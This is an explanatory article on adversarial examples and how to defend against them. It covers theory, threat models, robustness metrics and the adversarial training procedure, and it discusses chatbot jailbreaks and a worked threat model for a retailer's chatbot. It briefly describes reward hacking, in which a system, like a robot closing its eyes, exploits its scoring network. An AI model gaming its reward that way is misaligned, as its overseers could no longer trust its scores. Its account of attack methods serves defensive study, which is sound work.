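# Defending Machine-Learning Models Against Adversarial Examples: The Limits of Adversarial Training and How to Layer Defences

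## What adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Researchers have found them for nearly every kind of model they have tried, from the spam filters of the early 2000s to current image classifiers and chatbots. An attacker can use them to get spam past a filter or dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. They also show that a model can score very well on an ordinary test without having learned what its makers intended. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs labelled with their correct answers. It protects much better against the attacks used in training than against new ones, so operators often put other defences around the model.

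An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would alter the label. They printed a random handful of the altered pictures. AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich", though a person can hardly tell them from the originals. The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

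The counterpart for a language model is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help someone build a weapon, then help when the person rewords the request, even though it should still refuse.

An adversarial change must leave the correct answer the same. If someone repaints a photograph of a dog until it shows a cat, a classifier that returns "cat" has made no mistake. For pictures, researchers usually ensure this indirectly, by allowing only changes so small that a person would still give the original label.

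### Where the idea came from

The first attacks of this kind were on spam filters. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam classifiers by changing the body of an email. Those attackers could rewrite the whole message. Szegedy and colleagues later added the requirement that the change be tiny, and coined the term "adversarial example".

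They also discovered that an input made to fool one model often fools another, which is called transfer. They split a set of handwritten digits in two and trained a network on each half, so the networks had no training images in common. When they altered digits to fool the first network and then scaled up the alterations somewhat, the second network had an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow search with a single fast step, which made adversarial training practical, and offered a simple explanation of why the step works.

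### How tiny changes add up

Their account starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. It answers "yes" when the score is above some threshold. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, they can raise the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. Each change then raises the score, by ε·m·n in total, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of input values.

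A 224 × 224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 8/255 (eight brightness steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary digital image), the worst-case change moves the score by 8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, that is enough to raise the probability of "yes" from 9% to 91%.

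If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift in the score is ε·m·√n, about 0.012. Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the first shifts the score about 388 times as far as the random one. That ratio is √n, so it grows with the size of the picture. Testing a model with random noise can therefore falsely reassure a developer.

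Real networks show the same gap. Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.058 to make a small digit-reading network misclassify every image. Random noise at 0.1 caused no errors, and at 0.3 it caused errors on 5% of images.

### Why such inputs exist

Deep networks are not linear, so the arithmetic above cannot fully explain their adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks still behave linearly enough for the small changes to add up, because they are built from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. If so, whole regions of the space of possible images should fool a model, since the direction of the change matters more than the exact position. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" of that space, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack,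 the fast gradient sign method, computes how the model's error responds to each pixel value and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the error.

Later evidence favours the view that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than small pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change alters the classifier's answer. The distance needed to change the answer grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and it mostly stayed short in the directions between them too. The evidence supports strict linearity less well, though it is still consistent with the idea that many small effects add up. A test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version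 lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Attacks that take many small steps, recalculating the direction at each, also work better than single-step attacks, which should not happen if the network were close to linear.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks respond to such faint patterns because the patterns help predict the label. The paper defines a feature as any function f of the input. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it predicts the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input. Some features are useful but not robust, which means they predict well on ordinary data but a tiny change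 to the input can reverse what they indicate. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these features along with the ones people use.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Each image was assigned a random new class, altered slightly until an ordinary network classified it as that class, and relabelled to match. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. To test whether the alterations had added visible hints of the new class, a second version gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so that anything visible pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached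 43.7%.

This is strong evidence that such predictive patterns exist and that networks use them. It does not show that every adversarial example depends on them, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not. The patterns are also partly visible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a machine would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks can bring out a recognisable shape, such as a frog.

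Two newer proposals concern how networks store what they learn. The first involves superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The directions representing different features then overlap, so an attacker can shift the target a lot by changing many unrelated features slightly, much as in the linear sum. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only through an indirect measure. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, conclude that superposition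 is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

The superposition account may fit with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, labelled 70 of 100 features in a toy dataset as non-robust in advance, and adversarial training discarded exactly those 70. The test favoured this result, since the non-robust features were thirty times weaker than the others by design.

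The other proposal comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimated the number of independent directions of variation among all images that a network confidently classifies as, say, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. The network's "cat" region therefore fills nearly the whole space, and any picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had lower-dimensional regions. This is a correlation, since none of the networks had been trained to shrink the regions directly.

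Researchers have not settled on one explanation. Several accounts attribute transfer to something models share, whether similar weights, the same predictive patterns or the same overlaps between features, and this may matter more to a defender than which account is right. Copies of a model are therefore poor protection for one another. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on the same digits from different random starts and combined their answers. An attack aimed at only one network still gave the combination an error rate of 87.9%.

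### What the attacker may do

No model resists every attack, so a claim that a defence works needs a threat model, which defines what the attacker can change, what they know, how many tries they get and what counts as success. Success may mean causing any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

For pictures, the limit on change is usually a perturbation budget ε under some measure of size. The two most common measures can disagree sharply:

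- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value in the picture, each by a little.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere.

Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of only 1, but that change is almost 32 times the L-infinity budget. Spatial warping, which shifts, rotates or bends the picture, fits neither measure well. Moving a photograph of a striped shirt one pixel to the left may switch thousands of values between light and dark, yet nobody looking at it would notice. With free text, the attacker may write anything.

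Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to the input raise its error most. The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step that raises the error, trims the result back inside the budget, and repeats. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, but can still build the adversarial example on a different model and count on it transferring to the target.

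The number of tries is easy to leave out and can matter as much as the rest. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and a more than 99% chance in 500. Real tries are not independent. Near-copies of a failed prompt tend to fail as well, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than these figures.

### How to score a defence

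Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. One standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Ideally, the measure would count only inputs that no change within the budget could make the model misclassify. Testers can't check every possible change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may later lower it.

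Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Attack success rate and robust accuracy don't always add up to 100%. Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attacker who tries once on each of those 95 gets the model to mislabel 35. Robust accuracy is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and the attack success rate is 35 out of 95, or 37%.

A chatbot that refused every request would have a jailbreak attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Testers also report the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks, because either rate means little without the other.

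All of these figures depend on how hard the attacker tried. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If a defender blurs every picture before classifying it, an attack computed without the blur may fail where one that accounts for it may succeed. The defender needs to test against adaptive attacks to learn much about how the defence would perform against a determined opponent.

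### Where language differs from images

Most of these terms were developed for pictures and are harder to apply to text, because there is no agreed measure of a small change to a sentence. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while completely rewriting or translating the sentence can preserve it. Text therefore has no equivalent of "every picture within 8/255" for testers to search or for training to cover.

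Someone attempting a jailbreak also doesn't need to hide the alteration. An altered photograph may have to look unaltered to a person, but the author of a jailbreak is usually the user, who can make the prompt as long and strange as they like. In this respect, jailbreaks are more like the spam of 2004, which attackers could rewrite completely as long as it still served its purpose, than like the ostrich pictures.

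Scoring also differs between image classifiers and chatbots. A tester can automatically compare a picture's label with the right one, but a person or another model has to judge whether a chatbot's answer gave real help with something harmful. Two graders can therefore reach different attack success rates from the same transcripts.

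## Stating what the defence must withstand: the framing in Concrete Problems in AI Safety

A threat model describes an attacker, but it sometimes helps to ask first how a model should behave on any input unlike those it learned from. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an influential answer. It deals with accidents, in which a system designed for a particular task does something harmful and unexpected. One of the five research problems it sets out is distributional shift, where a model receives different inputs in use from those it received in training. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper, gave the example of a robot whose behaviour, learned on a factory floor, might not be safe enough for an office.

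Attacks give a model unfamiliar inputs, as distributional shift does, so much of what Amodei and colleagues wrote about shift also applies to defences. Some of it no longer holds when an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Doing well on new inputs, and noticing failure

Section 7 of the paper considers a model that developers train on inputs from one distribution, p₀, and then use on inputs from a possibly different distribution, p\*. A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. The developers usually have many labelled examples from p₀ but few or none from p\*. They want the model to perform well on p\* most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human help.

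Amodei and colleagues worried particularly about failures that nobody notices. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and often reports high confidence in its wrong transcripts. A cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash it with soap. Safety checks that are themselves trained models can fail in the same way. These include guard classifiers, separate models that judge whether to block a prompt or an answer, because they too are trained on a particular collection of prompts.

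### Why reweighting the training data breaks down

The simplest assumption about shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is that the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input does not. In symbols, p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), where x is the input and y the answer. Adversarial examples satisfy this assumption by definition.

Under covariate shift, a developer who knows how common each input is in training and in use can correct for the difference. Importance weighting gives each training example the weight w(x) = p\*(x)/p₀(x), so an input three times as common in use as in training counts three times. The weighted average of the model's errors on the training examples then estimates its error rate in use, and the developer can retrain the model to reduce that average.

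However, a few examples can end up with nearly all the weight. Suppose each input is a single number. In training, the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and in use the mean shifts to 3. The weight of an example x is then e^(3x − 4.5), which is about 0.01 at x = 0 and about 1,800 at x = 4. Of 100,000 training examples, only about 135 lie above 3, compared with half of the inputs in use. About three lie above 4, and on average they carry 16% of the total weight.

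The effective sample size is roughly the number of examples drawn directly from p\* that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals (Σw)²/Σw². The average weight is 1, so for a large sample this comes to the number of examples divided by the mean squared weight. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, calculated the mean squared weight for normal distributions of this kind as e^(dλ²), where d is the number of values in each input and λ is the shift in each value. Here d is 1 and λ is 3, so the mean squared weight is e⁹, or about 8,100, and the 100,000 examples are worth about 12 drawn directly from p\*.

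This is much worse for pictures, because d is in the exponent. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If they varied independently and each shifted by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the mean squared weight would be about 22 trillion. That figure is too high for real pictures, whose pixel values are far from independent. But Maia Polo and Vicente also proved that including more values in each input cannot raise the effective share of the sample. In one simulation, they trained decision trees with the exact weights and made the answer depend on only one input value. The trees' predictions still got worse as the number of irrelevant values grew.

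Importance weighting also needs every input that occurs in use to have some chance of occurring in training. Otherwise p₀(x) is zero and there is no example to reweight. Defenders often lack such examples, since a collection of ordinary photographs contains no pictures with adversarial noise added.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the weights vary enormously unless the two distributions are close. They also objected that a developer without labels from p\* cannot test the covariate shift assumption, so it may fail silently. One alternative they discussed was to estimate only the model's error rate on new, unlabelled inputs. This can be useful even when the inputs are too strange for anyone to predict their labels, because a high estimate is enough to warn that the model is unreliable. The method still relies on assumptions about how errors arise, such as the independence of certain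 errors, and an attacker might well violate these assumptions.

Another option is to prepare for the worst case. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews distributionally robust optimisation, in which the developer specifies a set of distributions that p\* might be and trains the model to keep its error low on the worst of them. Adversarial training is similar, with the perturbation budget defining the set of possible changes to an input. Either way, the developer has to choose the set in advance, and the training gives little assurance about anything outside it.

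### Training on several distributions

The most practical advice in Section 7 is to train on several distributions, in the hope that a model that works on all of them will also work on a new one. One of the paper's authors had found this to be true in speech recognition. Amodei and colleagues added that the developer should stress-test the model on distributions substantially different from all those used in training, and that the system should still be able to detect inputs too novel to judge well.

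If a speech recogniser has trained on recordings from ten noisy cafés, for example, recordings from an eleventh café are a weak test, and a strong accent on a bad phone line would reveal more. The equivalent test for a defence against attacks uses kinds of attack left out of training.

A system that detects a strange input still needs a way to handle it. It can ask a person, but there may be no time, or it may be unclear what to ask. It can also fall back on a cautious action. A robot can sometimes gather more information, for instance by moving closer to someone it can't hear.

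Amodei and colleagues also compared a machine-learning system to software with a contract, a statement of what it will do and under which conditions. Most trained models have a very weak contract, because they are guaranteed to perform well only if the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training inputs. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds. A threat model can be seen as an attempt to write a more useful contract, which names the changes a system has to withstand.

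### Where the paper deals with attackers

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking, not in Section 7. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might simply close its eyes. If a neural network scores the robot's work, the robot might instead find situations that the network scores wrongly. These would be adversarial examples, which the paper calls "adversarial counterexamples". The system can find them without a malicious person's involvement because it makes many attempts and is rewarded for whichever ones work.

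"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "counterexample resistance" as one remedy for reward hacking, and adversarial training as a way to achieve it. Amodei and colleagues cautioned that this addresses only a subset of reward hacking. For example, training a robot's vision network on altered pictures would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, because that does not depend on the network misreading a picture. They also suggested combining several rewards, for example by taking the average or the lowest, since a combination may be harder to exploit. But some bad behaviour might still exploit all of the rewards in a correlated way, which is also a central problem for layered defences.

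"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions attacks by malicious people near the end, in a list of related topics outside its scope. It distinguishes "security", such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system, from "abuse", such as a criminal training a system to break into websites. A jailbreak can be both, because the user attacks a legitimate chatbot to use it against someone else.

This division made sense for a paper about accidents, but it means a defender has to put together the goals from one part of the paper, the training method from another and the attacker from a list at the back.

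### What changes when someone chooses the inputs

Under ordinary shift, p\* does not depend on the model's particular weaknesses, so the average error rate on p\* is a reasonable measure of performance. But an attacker can study the model first and choose p\* to exploit those weaknesses. If a filter misclassifies one image in 1,000, an attacker who finds that image can send it 1,000 times, and the filter will be wrong every time.

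In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) used this argument to show that a classifier that must always answer cannot avoid high error rates on arbitrary inputs, so a classifier needs the option to abstain. Amodei and colleagues treated recognising failure as one of two goals, but it becomes a requirement when the attacker can choose any input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that abstaining can work in principle. In their setting, the developer trains a classifier on labelled examples from p₀. An attacker who knows everything about that classifier then chooses a batch of test inputs, however strange. The developer sees the batch without labels and decides which inputs to reject.

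The Rejectron algorithm looks for a second classifier that agrees with the original on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search. This catches an attacker who sends 1,000 copies of one misclassified image, because the second classifier can disagree on every copy without contradicting the training data. The guarantee limits both the wrong answers that get through and the ordinary inputs that the system rejects. Both limits shrink roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d now measures how complex the allowed classifiers are. The guarantee cannot limit how many of the attacker's inputs the system rejects, but rejecting those does little harm.

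The method is seriously limited in practice because it needs a batch of inputs, whereas a chatbot has to answer each prompt as it arrives (though an operator could run the check daily and act on the results afterwards). The search for a rival classifier can also take far too long. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, rejecting a whole test set at once is computationally equivalent to rejecting inputs one by one. Without those assumptions, an efficient method even for linear classifiers would overcome a long-standing barrier in learning theory. They did find an efficient method for linear classifiers when the learner can obtain labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. These results give operators of large neural networks no guarantee,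 so operators have to measure how well a detector works.

Experiments also suggest that resisting attacks and coping with ordinary shift are separate abilities. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 image models and reports a trade-off between the two within the same architecture. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. The adversarially trained versions did worse than ordinary CLIP both on a set of unaltered but difficult photographs, where they got 34% right, and on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached, where they got 32% right.

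A model's robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of its robustness to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a study of 204 models, found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. A defender should therefore state the ordinary changes and the attacks separately, and test for both.

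### How later work separated accidents from attacks

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned several safety problems into small games on a grid, including one for distributional shift and one for adversaries. In the shift game, they trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava, then moved the edge of the lake by one cell. Reaching the goal earned 50 points and each step took away one, but after the move the algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5. In some runs they went straight at the lava, and in others they bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

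In the adversary game, the player chooses between two boxes. A foe predicts the choice from past behaviour and puts the reward in the box the player is less likely to pick. The foe can exploit any predictable pattern, so the best strategy is to choose at random. A2C learned to do this and scored close to the best possible. Rainbow relied on the random moves included in its training for exploration, and did poorly once they were nearly phased out.

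The lava game rewards caution, such as keeping well away from the edge, while the foe game rewards being unpredictable. The scores are hard to compare because the algorithms trained against the same foe they later faced but never saw the altered lava lake in training. A good score against the foe is therefore weak evidence of how A2C would handle a new one.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) added attacks to the main list of safety problems. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. They put attacks under "robustness", alongside rare and extreme events, and criticised the focus on tiny changes to images. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to make it look almost identical to a harmless program, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image. Goldwasser and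 colleagues had made a similar point about filters for explicit images, citing evidence that real spammers used obvious alterations such as a large coloured rectangle.

Hendrycks and colleagues called for work on visible attacks, attacks whose form the defender doesn't know beforehand, and attackers who can only send inputs and see outputs. They also suggested that research on attacks and research on rare events might eventually merge, since a system built for the worst case may also cope better with rare events that occur by chance. The CLIP results are a reason not to assume this will happen automatically.

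They treated the detection of strange inputs as a separate task, useful against both accidents and misuse. Malicious users have an incentive to try new strategies because familiar ones are easier to catch. A detector must also raise few false alarms, or the people who receive its warnings will start to ignore them. In 2021, detectors for large images still could not reliably flag random noise as unusual.

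*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) focuses mainly on the human side of this, comparing three of the five original problems with real failures. Distributional shift was not among the three, but the cases bear on the advice to ask a person for help. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too much. A defence that passes doubtful cases to a person has the same weakness if that person is busy, bored or missing.

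Another of their cases shows how the covariate shift assumption can fail. IBM's Watson system for recommending cancer treatments did not adapt when a new drug led doctors to revise the guidelines for lung cancer. The right treatment had changed even though the patients were the same. The same happens to a chatbot when the law or the company's policy on what it may say changes.

Raji and Dobbe also objected to judging safety only by the designer's intentions, since this leaves out other people whom a system can harm. They wanted those people to have a say in the safety requirements. A threat model is a natural place to include their input, because it must define which harms count.

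### A worked threat model

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argued in 2018 that anyone studying a set of attack rules for security purposes should give at least one realistic example in which those rules would apply. The example here is an invented chain of garden centres with a chatbot that answers customers' typed questions and uploaded photographs about plants, pests and products. The chatbot runs on a language model that anyone can download, and some of the chain's products could help someone make a poison or an explosive.

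- Who might attack, and why? Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon from products in the shop. The chain deals separately with pranksters who only want an embarrassing screenshot.
- What can the attacker change? Everything they send, including the language, the length of the prompt and any writing in a photograph. There is no perturbation budget.
- What does the attacker know? They can download the underlying model and use its weights to prepare attacks. They cannot see the chain's filters, but the chain assumes they will work out roughly what the filters block.
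- How many tries do they get? Each account can send 50 messages a day. The chain assumes that one person might run 20 accounts for 30 days, which allows 30,000 tries, and might learn from every failure.
- What counts as success? A single answer that gives a working step towards a weapon. Two outside graders judge the answers, and a chemist settles disagreements. If the tries were independent, keeping the chance of even one success below 5% would require a success rate below about 1 in 585,000 per try.
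- What must keep working? The chatbot handles 20,000 harmless questions a day, and the false refusal rate must stay below 0.5%, or 100 questions. Testers also measure it separately for questions about pesticides and fertilisers, which look most like attacks.
- Which ordinary changes must it cope with? New products, unfamiliar pests, blurred photographs, spelling mistakes and languages that were rare in its training data.
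- What happens when the system is unsure? It quotes the product label and offers to pass the question to staff. They can read 150 referrals a day, so the system must not send more than that, and a manager checks each week that someone has read them. Anyone who may have swallowed something poisonous gets the emergency number immediately.
- What will the testers hold back? At least two kinds of attack that nobody used in building the defence.
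- What does the threat model leave out? Stolen staff passwords and tampering with the training data, which the chain's ordinary computer security has to cover.
- Who can change these answers? The developers, shop staff and a poisons specialist review them together every three months, and also after any successful attack or change in the law.

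## How to train a model on its own adversarial examples, and what that achieves

A developer whose threat model sets a perturbation budget can turn it directly into a training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

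Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the input. S is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as all changes of at most 8/255 per value. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Solving the inner part means searching for the allowed change that raises the loss most, which is an attack. Solving the outer part means searching for weights that keep the average loss low under that attack, which is training.

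If the loss on an input stayed low for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could fool the model on that input. Training can't show this because the inner search finds strong attacks but not necessarily the strongest. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with none far above the rest. This suggests that a single search usually comes close to the worst change that gradients can find, though the test can't rule out a rare, worse one.

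### The training loop

The loop has four settings: the budget ε, the step size α, the number of attack steps K and the learning rate.

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Start each attack at a random point, by adding a random amount between −ε and +ε to every value.
3. Calculate the gradient, which is how the loss responds to each value, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
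4. Project the result back into the budget: reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Calculate the loss on the attacked pictures, using the original labels, and update the weights to lower it.
7. Go on to the next batch and compute new attacks, since the weights have changed.

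A classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its score is 2x₁ − 3x₂, it answers "yes" when the score is above zero, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability p of "yes". The input is (0.6, 0.3) and the correct answer is "yes". The score is 0.3, so the classifier answers correctly. Let ε be 0.1, α be 0.08 and the learning rate be 0.5.

- The random start adds (−0.05, −0.04), which gives (0.55, 0.26), a score of 0.32 and p = 0.58.
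- The gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs is −(1 − p) × (2, −3), or about (−0.84, 1.26). Only the signs matter, so the attack lowers the first value by 0.08 and raises the second by 0.08. The total change is now (−0.13, 0.04).
- The first value has moved too far, so projection trims its change to −0.1. The attacked input is (0.50, 0.34), the score is −0.02, and the classifier wrongly answers "no".
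- The gradient with respect to the weights is −(1 − p) × (0.50, 0.34), where p is now 0.495. The update moves the weights from (2, −3) to about (2.13, −2.91). The attacked input now scores 0.07, so the classifier is right again.

A second attack step would have reached (0.50, 0.40), which scores −0.2 with the old weights and still −0.1 with the new ones. The single step missed the worst case, and one update was not enough to fix it.

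Adversarial training updates the weights as if the attacked picture were an ordinary training example, even though changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst input also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not perfectly smooth and the attacks are only approximately the worst, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss under attack still fell steadily.

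One CIFAR-10 network, trained against a seven-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, correctly classified 50.0% of test pictures under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The network also had to be large. Small networks that could learn the task in ordinary training sometimes gave the same answer to every picture when trained against strong attacks.

### Choosing the settings

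The budget should come from the threat model, since protection can drop quickly against larger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after attacks exceeded that size. But defending against a large budget may be impossible, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture a uniform grey.

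More attack steps bring the inner search closer to the worst case, but each one takes time, and the loss levels off after a few. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range, 16/255 wide, from any random start. Some developers begin with few steps and add more as the model improves. According to Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, this shortens training and helps accuracy on unaltered pictures.

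The original objective uses only attacked pictures, so it gives a developer no direct way to favour accuracy on unaltered ones. A 2019 method called TRADES does. As Bai and colleagues explain, it divides a model's errors under attack into natural errors, where the model is wrong even about the unaltered picture, and boundary errors, where it is right until an allowed change alters its answer. Training then minimises

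L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's output for the original picture and f(x′) its output for an attacked version. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an attack can move the model's output, so a higher β favours robustness and a lower one favours ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it can also learn from unlabelled pictures. Its weakness is that it pulls the two outputs together even when the model is wrong about the original.

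RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows a rough comparison between a TRADES model and one of the same design from Mądry and colleagues. The TRADES model classifies 84.92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 53.08% under attack, so it makes natural errors on 15.08% of pictures and boundary errors on another 31.84%. The other model gets 87.14% and 44.04%. The TRADES model is therefore about nine points more accurate under attack and about two points less accurate on unaltered pictures, though it used a very slightly smaller budget.

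Extra training data can improve accuracy on both adversarial and unaltered pictures. RobustBench lists two models of the same design from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), one trained with extra data and one without. With the extra data, robust accuracy rose from 57.14% to 65.87%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 85.29% to 91.10%.

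The supply of suitable real pictures is limited, so later developers used image generators to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues compared seven generator settings that produced pictures of different quality. Better pictures lowered the loss that a given amount of computation could reach. When the pictures were poor, it was better to use more of the computation for a larger model and less for additional pictures. One of their models, trained only on synthetic pictures, reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%, above the previous record of 71.07%.

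### What it costs

As a rule of thumb, adversarial training with K attack steps needs K + 1 forward and backward passes through the network where ordinary training needs one, so ten steps require eleven passes. The actual increase in computation is somewhat smaller, because the attack steps need gradients only for the picture and not for the weights.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured training compute in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three. In adversarial training, ten attack steps take 20, and the attack needs one more pass on the unaltered picture. The TRADES loss then takes two forward passes and a double-sized backward pass equivalent to four. The total is 27, or nine times the compute of an ordinary step. Larger networks and datasets increase it further. Their best model needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to learn to sort pictures only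 32 pixels wide into ten classes.

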